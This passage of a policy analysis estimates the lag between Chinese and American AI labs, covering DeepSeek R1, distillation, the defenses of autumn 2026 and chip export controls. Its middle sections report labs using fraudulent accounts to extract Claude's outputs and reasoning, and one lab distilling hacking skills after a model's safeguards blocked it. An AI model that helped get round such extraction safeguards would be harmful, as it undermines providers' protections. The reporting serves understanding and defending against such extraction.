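On this view, a firm's own research produces new knowledge and also lets it understand other people's. A follower that cut its experiments to save money would gradually lose the ability to follow. In a fast-moving field it might never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm can't easily buy the ability by hiring experts either, because much of the relevant knowledge is about how the firm itself works, and people learn it only by working there. This could explain why Z.ai uses almost as large a share of its R&D compute outside final training runs as OpenAI does.

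The argument is a weak objection to the idea that Chinese labs can copy quickly, though, because they plainly have absorptive capacity. Hassabis himself says China has world-class engineering. But Cohen and Levinthal show that this capacity costs money, so a comparison that counts only the follower's final training run underestimates the cost of copying.

The strongest doubts that copying is easy come from military technology. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the common assumption that rising powers can free ride on the research of more advanced ones. It compares Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships, with modern China, which struggled to imitate the American F-22 fighter despite espionage, foreign investment and access to global trade.

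Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. They report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and the number of ways parts can be incompatible grows much faster than the number of parts. An imitator has an advantage only if it can easily build the industrial base and the innovator's know-how spreads. Neither is true of modern fighters, because much of the know-how is tacit. Thousands of specialists have it, and nobody has fully written it down. Mauro Gilli gives the example of jet engines in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*. China had worked on them since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

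Training a frontier model also involves tacit knowledge. Pilz and colleagues call it a sophisticated engineering challenge that money for compute alone can't solve. But AI models differ from fighters in ways that help an imitator. Tiny impurities in a turbine blade can destroy an engine, whereas an error in a training run usually just wastes computer time, and the lab can fix it and try again. A lab can also compare its model's scores with the leader's the same day, while an air force may not learn how its fighter compares until a war. And researchers in both countries use mostly the same programming tools and read the same papers.

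The production problems that Gilli and Gilli describe are much more like those of making advanced chips. A Chinese lab doesn't have to solve the chipmaking problems as long as it can buy or rent the chips.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) left open whether military applications of AI would spread quickly. They might, giving innovators little advantage, because private companies drive AI development. But they might also prove harder to develop from commercial AI than many people expected. Language models, at least, have spread quickly.

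### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

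R1 surprised people who had assumed a longer lag. According to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, most analysts of military AI had believed China trailed by several years.

OpenAI disclosed that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, along with a handful of complete examples of the model's reasoning. But it kept the algorithm, the training problems, the reward rules and the model's size secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

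So DeepSeek knew that the goal was reachable and roughly in which direction to look, but it didn't have the recipe. Its paper on R1 describes two approaches that it tried without success. One was to grade each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, an idea OpenAI itself had published promising results on in 2023. The other was a search method like the one in DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. DeepSeek therefore paid for some failed experiments of its own, and at least one of them followed a public lead. (OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also used distillation.)

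The training itself was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at about $294,000, roughly 5 percent of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3's final training run. OpenAI's step may have been cheap too, since Epoch AI assumed that training each of OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used for its base model. Both DeepSeek figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, so they don't show what copying o1 cost.

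The press first reported on an OpenAI reasoning project, called Q\*, in November 2023, about ten months before o1-preview. If OpenAI started then and DeepSeek started on the day OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek took about 44 percent as long to release R1. That is faster than Mansfield's average of 70 percent but not unusual for his sample. But both starting dates are doubtful. OpenAI had probably begun earlier, and DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. Counting from that paper, DeepSeek took eleven months, and R1 looks more like a parallel project that OpenAI's announcement sped up than a copy.

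Either way, 100 to 1 cannot be the ratio of time. If DeepSeek had needed only a hundredth of the time that OpenAI did, its 130 days would mean that OpenAI, founded in 2015, had spent 36 years on the work.

Alibaba and Google were quick as well, both releasing experimental reasoning models before the end of 2024. By contrast, Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4, whose advantage came more from the scale of its training. Two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that a follower can copy a new method quickly if it already has a strong model to apply it to, while matching the leader's scale takes much longer.

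### Why a follower can still take the lead

Gilli and Gilli point out that an imitator can spend what it saves on improving the technology, and may then outperform the innovator. In 1905, the Japanese navy mostly used warships built in Britain. Japan bought foreign designs, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1912–13, it could commission two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts.

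The follower saves less as it gets closer, because at the frontier nobody else has yet found the experiment that works. A lab that wants to go further has to run its own twenty experiments. Followers are therefore likely to catch up quickly and then stay a little way behind, as Chinese labs have done, unless they can pay for enough exploration of their own. But Cohen and Levinthal argue that the ability to learn from others and the ability to solve new problems develop in much the same way. If so, a lab that has become good at copying has also acquired much of what it needs to invent.

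For example, Google invented the transformer, which Hassabis himself cites as a breakthrough. OpenAI copied the design and used it to build GPT-4, which stayed ahead of Google's models for about a year.

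## How do Chinese labs learn from American models, and how much does it shorten the lag?

Z.ai is much closer to the frontier than its compute budget would predict, so it is probably learning a lot from others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with less compute to keep up. The lab can find better algorithms and data before labs with more compute do, replicate their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. Each method shortens the lag only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the others, because doubling every lab's efficiency wouldn't change their order.

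### Products, people and things for sale

A follower can start by copying the decision about what to build. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models. (An unnamed source told the newsletter that DeepSeek would otherwise probably be working on self-driving cars.)

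Research ideas spread through papers, blog posts and, as ChinaTalk notes, house parties in San Francisco. Researchers who change jobs also bring know-how that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Over half of the world's leading AI researchers were undergraduates at Chinese universities, and a growing number of them stay in China to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese labs may therefore depend less than they once did on people returning from America.

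A lab that stole a model's parameters would have the model itself, with no lag. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) reports that American companies have invested heavily in preventing such theft. None of the estimates below includes a separate figure for theft.

Labs also buy training data and practice environments from vendors. The environments are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. The leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones. ChinaTalk says vendors often sell the same products more widely, and far more cheaply, some months later. A follower that pays a tenth of the price gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere.

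Chinese labs also use American models to do research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments and advance research on model architecture, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. This benefit is separate from training on Claude's answers, and hiding Claude's reasoning wouldn't necessarily stop it.

### What a student model gains from its teacher

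Distillation began as a legitimate research technique. Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed it in 2015, according to Quanta Magazine. Researchers were then running many models side by side to get better answers, which was expensive, and the three wanted to transfer what those models had learned into a single model.

A model that recognizes pictures assigns a probability to every possible label. For a picture of a wolf, it might assign 80 percent to "wolf", 19 percent to "dog" and 1 percent to everything else. A student that trains on these numbers learns that wolves look like dogs, which it couldn't learn from the single word "wolf". Language models assign probabilities in the same way to the next token. Training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

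$$-\sum_{y} p_T(y)\,\log p_S(y)$$

Here $p_T(y)$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to token $y$, and $p_S(y)$ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two probabilities match for every token. Commercial models usually return only text, not probabilities, so a distiller needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

American labs now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Imitation helps most at the start of this training, because a model has to succeed at a task before it can learn from the reward. If a model solves a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts, it can get a solution far sooner from a stronger model. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time needs only two queries on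 average. After training on many such solutions, the student might succeed once in five attempts, which makes its own reinforcement learning practical.

Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

The formula also shows why a student model tends to perform worse than its teacher on the skills it copies. The student reproduces the teacher's mistakes and, unless it imitates perfectly, adds its own. In an April 2026 White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. But if software can check the answers, a lab can go beyond imitation by training only on the teacher's correct answers and then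 continuing with reinforcement learning. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that the memorandum's claim no longer consistently holds, and cites the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

The most valuable thing to copy is the teacher model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, according to an Anthropic post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, a student model trained only on that number learns nothing about how to get there, but one trained on three pages of working can learn which approach to try first and when to give up on it. This is why American companies hide the full reasoning.

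Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skills less well. ChinaTalk points out that developers who program with Claude can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese lab can check whether the code works. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning, and student models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly.

CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has improved its model by distillation, others can freely distill from that model. When Chinese labs distill from an American model, it runs on American computers, which leaves their own scarce chips free for other work.

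### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. It made its 2026 accusation on February 12, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google also published evidence of such campaigns that month, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

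Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers campaigns that it attributes to seven Chinese labs with high confidence. It gives counts for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
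| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The last column is the count divided by the number of days. In that column, DeepSeek's rate of querying Claude is more than three times Moonshot's, although Moonshot's total is larger. Anthropic says the other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, used other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a reselling service that Anthropic believes it set up to collect them.

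The counts measure effort better than benefit. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for example, went into cleaning up material it had already collected. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data. He thought the campaigns Anthropic described in February probably had a very mixed impact. But a narrow campaign can matter a lot if it targets the right skill. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai distilled hacking skills from another American lab's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because of its safeguards.

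Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly equaled Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic hasn't observed any attempt to distill Mythos Preview, which isn't open to the public, so Z.ai probably reached that level with help from other models and its own work.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period. If that's true, anyone who tested a Chinese model through its maker's own service might have been testing Claude without knowing it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it rented itself, so this problem doesn't affect its estimate of an eight-month lag.

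In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, they wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". They also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million.

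The claim that distillation is the core goes well beyond what Anthropic has shown. Millions of exchanges are evidence that a lab wanted the data, but they don't show how well its models would have done without it. ByteDance is not among the six companies or among the seven labs in Anthropic's report. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading labs, objects that people now treat distillation as something the whole country does.

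### Denials, and the case for efficiency

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February did not respond publicly at first. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot could be right about the source of the gains and still have collected Claude's answers.

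Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave Osmonbekov another explanation. A transformer compares each piece of a text with all the others, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Burke says that Chinese labs, short of chips, found algorithms that reduce this complexity about tenfold, while American labs at first used more compute.

ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains the short lag. It argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there's little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster, and that American labs can adopt the improvements Chinese labs find. This is a good objection when Chinese labs publish their methods, but it's weaker for improvements that American labs are slow to adopt because they have chips to spare.

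*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues against the view that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without American models. It accepts that training on those models' outputs, known as distillation, is a very efficient way to get a model to reason initially, but denies that this is the main driver of Chinese progress. Once a lab's models can reason, it can train them further on problems with checkable answers, which requires chips but not another model's outputs.

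Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is some evidence that Chinese labs deliberately train on American models' outputs, but a model can also pick up these habits from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the internet.

### How many months is following worth?

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American labs. The estimate relies heavily on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress and several agencies to help companies counter distillation.

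According to ChinaTalk, IFP argues that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. Going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, but it calibrated this estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

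The second step implies a particular rate of growth. The formula that related OpenAI's and Z.ai's budgets to a lag works here too, with the compute advantage in place of the budget ratio and, in place of the yearly fall in costs, the factor $G$ by which labs in both countries multiply their effective compute (chips times algorithmic efficiency) every year. To get 13 months from a 16-fold advantage, $G$ has to be about 13. That is much faster than the 3.6-fold yearly fall in costs, because labs also spend more on chips each year. Small changes to these numbers matter:

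| Compute advantage | Yearly growth | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the actual lag is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 16 times | 8-fold | 16 months | 9.5 months |
| 16 times | 20-fold | 11 months | 4.5 months |
| 9 times | 13-fold | 10 months | 4 months |

The last row uses Parrack's figure, which compares whole countries rather than top labs.

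The third step is the weakest. In DeepSeek's experiment, a small model that had been poor at mathematics learned from a stronger one. Weak models gain more from this than capable ones do, and Alibaba and Moonshot now train large models that already reason well. It's also hard to estimate how many months of general progress a jump on one mathematics test represents.

Subtracting 6.5 months for following from the estimated 13-month lead from compute alone leaves exactly the 6.5 months that 80,000 Hours gives for the actual lag. That calculation includes no help from bought environments, returning staff, stolen secrets or Chinese inventions. ChinaTalk thinks that these other channels do help, and that following is therefore worth a bit more than 6.5 months. If so, either compute alone should give a lead of more than 13 months or something else is holding Chinese labs back. ChinaTalk also suspects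 that American labs are another two months ahead with models they haven't released. Adding those months would make the lag about nine months with following and 15 to 16 without, so the headline figures apparently leave them out.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives a somewhat lower estimate. He told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the present gap at three to six months, so distillation would be shortening the lag by nearly that much. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by both stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls.

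All these figures measure how much following American models has contributed so far. A lab that lost access to American models' outputs would put more effort into its own data and reinforcement learning, so it would probably lose less than the full 6.5 months.

### What would happen if American labs held back?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people deciding whether to slow down need to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. A slowdown in America would affect mainly the second part. ChinaTalk works through two versions of it.

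In one, American labs keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer, perhaps for safety tests. Chinese labs then have to wait longer for something to copy. For example, suppose that a Chinese lab can match an American model six months after its public release by following, or 13 months after the American lab finishes it by working alone:

| Extra delay before release | Chinese lab matches the finished model after | Lag that the public sees |
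|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| 18 months | 13 months | None; the Chinese model comes out 5 months earlier |

In this example, a six-month delay does the United States no harm and doubles its lead in unreleased models. With longer delays, the lead stops growing because the Chinese lab no longer needs the American model. Public rankings would then show China catching up or even ahead, although the American lab had reached the same level more than a year earlier. The example treats following as all or nothing, but a real lab would keep learning from older models in the meantime. In its own conclusion, which is more cautious than the table, ChinaTalk expects longer delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

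In the other version, American labs limit their inputs, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects them to lose a chunk of their lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If American labs gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold on IFP's numbers, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese labs still made up 6.5 months by following, a little over three months would remain. If following instead halved the lead, nearly five would remain. Even if following made up the full 6.5 months, American labs would have to give up three-quarters of their compute to lose the whole lead.

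But a one-time cut does less harm than a lasting cap. If American labs stopped adding chips while Chinese labs kept adding them, the American advantage would shrink every year. ChinaTalk's optimism therefore depends partly on China remaining short of chips.

Limits on automated research could also set American labs back further than this arithmetic suggests. IFP converts compute to months using past growth, but Amodei says that progress has sped up because AI now helps to build AI. If he's right, giving up that help would slow American labs in a way that the compute figures don't measure, while Chinese labs could keep using AI in their own research.

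The argument may also count the same months of lead twice. If American companies block distillation, the lead grows, but Chinese labs then depend less on new American models, so a slowdown in America would slow them less. A plan that relies on both effects needs to subtract the overlap.

### The defenses of autumn 2026

Anthropic tightened its protections against distillation during 2026. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and automatic filters look for attempts to extract the original reasoning. On October 12, the company said that distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens than before. The filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in fewer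 than 1 percent.

These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. The protections might also cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since September 24, the company has billed customers for some blocked requests, which can include legitimate ones.

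Cutting the data by 99 percent would probably reduce the benefit by less than 99 percent, because a model likely learns more from the first million good examples than from the hundredth million. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to triple its small model's score, though matching a frontier model takes far more than that.

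The best sign so far that the defenses work comes from anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was delayed, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, smaller model. Reuters also reported that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that hidden reasoning is now a problem for DeepSeek. But new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on November 19 and could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, so its release date won't show how much the safeguards contributed to the delay.

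Test results by subject might help show whether hidden reasoning or a shortage of chips is holding Chinese models back. If hidden reasoning is the obstacle, they should lose more ground in long mathematical reasoning than in programming, where the actions remain visible, whereas a shortage of chips would hurt both.

Some people in China would welcome the loss of access. Zhang Yiming, who founded ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites two explanations from the press. One is that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The other, from the Chinese outlet LatePost, is that he thinks copying Claude can keep narrowing the gap but can hardly put a lab ahead. If he's right, the American defenses could set Chinese labs back some months now and also push them toward the research they would need to take the lead.

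## What do the chip export controls restrict, and how much computing power do Chinese labs have?

IFP estimates that compute alone would put the United States 13 months ahead, based on a 16-fold American advantage in computing power. The advantage is that large partly because American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can get. It would be larger if those companies hadn't found many ways to buy, rent or smuggle American chips.

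### What each rule measures

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. Its rule of October 7, 2022, covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. A chip fell under the rule only if it performed calculations fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its H100 chip and selling the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

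A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed. BIS now rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. Chips below the limit can still need a license if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise reach the same total with more, smaller chips. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the controls also apply to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they take delivery.

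Processors also need fast memory. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right next to the processor. The restriction is based on how many gigabytes per second the memory delivers per square millimeter.

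Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American rules, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The H20 calculates slowly, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. That summer, the government let Nvidia sell the chip after all.

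In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now considers license applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer has to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

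Under these rules, a Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia that Nvidia couldn't sell it in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules didn't apply because a data center that rents out computing capacity doesn't ship anything to its customer.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of that gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or, by the estimate in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Customers can't avoid the limit by splitting their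 work among linked data centers. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out two gaps in the rule. The rule doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the one that picks the next video on TikTok. ChinaTalk thinks TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is the main customer of the company that runs the two largest rental sites in Malaysia, and BIS would have to work out what ByteDance is really computing there.

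In early December 2026, the position was as follows:

| What a Chinese company wants | What the American rule measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips | TPP, performance per area, location of headquarters | License needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200 and similar chips | TPP, memory bandwidth, volume, buyer | BIS decides case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| High-bandwidth memory | Bandwidth per area | Restricted |
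| A large cluster rented abroad | Total TPP, location of headquarters | Supplier needs a license |
| Gaming and design graphics cards | TPP, performance per area | Legal if below the limits |

Some data center operators that already rent to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. So the rental rule is in force but has yet to affect existing contracts.

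### Why Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved

In January 2026, China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Deliveries were still minimal in July.

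Beijing had at least two reasons. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that the domestic industry has customers while it improves. It also reportedly worries that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they pass through the United States on the way to China. Washington imposed that detour to collect a 25 percent tariff.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. That quarter's sales can account for only a small part of those 600,000, because $2.4 billion would come to just $4,000 a chip, far below the price of an H200.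 On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and didn't explain why. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

So Chinese labs are short of compute partly because of their own government's choices. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Beijing has grown more confident in its domestic supply chain, which may be why the controls hardly came up when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

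### Bought, rented, smuggled and homemade chips

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips available to Chinese companies from all sources and estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same figure by estimating how much computing power China's chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and other applications require.

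The agreement offers limited reassurance because the demand estimate depends heavily on the share of China's chips assumed to be working at a given moment. The estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes a share of only 20 percent. At 10 percent, the low end of the range the article considers, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

IFP's newer estimate is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The table combines these totals with IFP's shares for each source, as given in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*:

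| Source of compute | 2026 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2027, forecast without the new rental rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled | 0.9 million | 0.6 million |
| Bought legally | 2.7 million together with Chinese-made chips | 2.3 million |
| Made in China | see above | 3.1 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The 2027 figures for the last two sources follow from IFP's forecast that American designs will supply about 65 percent of the total, assuming all the rented chips are American. The fall in smuggled compute is suspicious because chips already in China don't leave, so IFP may not have counted the same things in its two sets of shares.

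Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimate China's AI computing power will reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop on 16-bit numbers, so if their estimate counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. That roughly matches IFP's total of 2.7 million, which excludes rented and smuggled chips. The match may be a coincidence, because the IDC and Inspur estimate could include some smuggled chips.

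Chinese firms also legally buy chips other than those Washington has argued about. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards to run AI. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

Rented chips are more useful for training frontier models than Chinese-made ones because they sit in much larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of what is usable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, 94 percent is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.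 They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from them. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling rather than a likely value, and is twice IFP's total for all sources.

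Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 was roughly a third of China's compute at the time.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. When Malaysia began requiring export permits, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, so enforcement seems to reduce smuggling through this route.

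### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Huawei is China's leading chip designer. Its Ascend 950 series includes the 950DT, which Tom's Hardware compares with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 2 | 35 to 50 | 17.5 to 25 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19.2 to 22 | about 5 times |
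| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 times |

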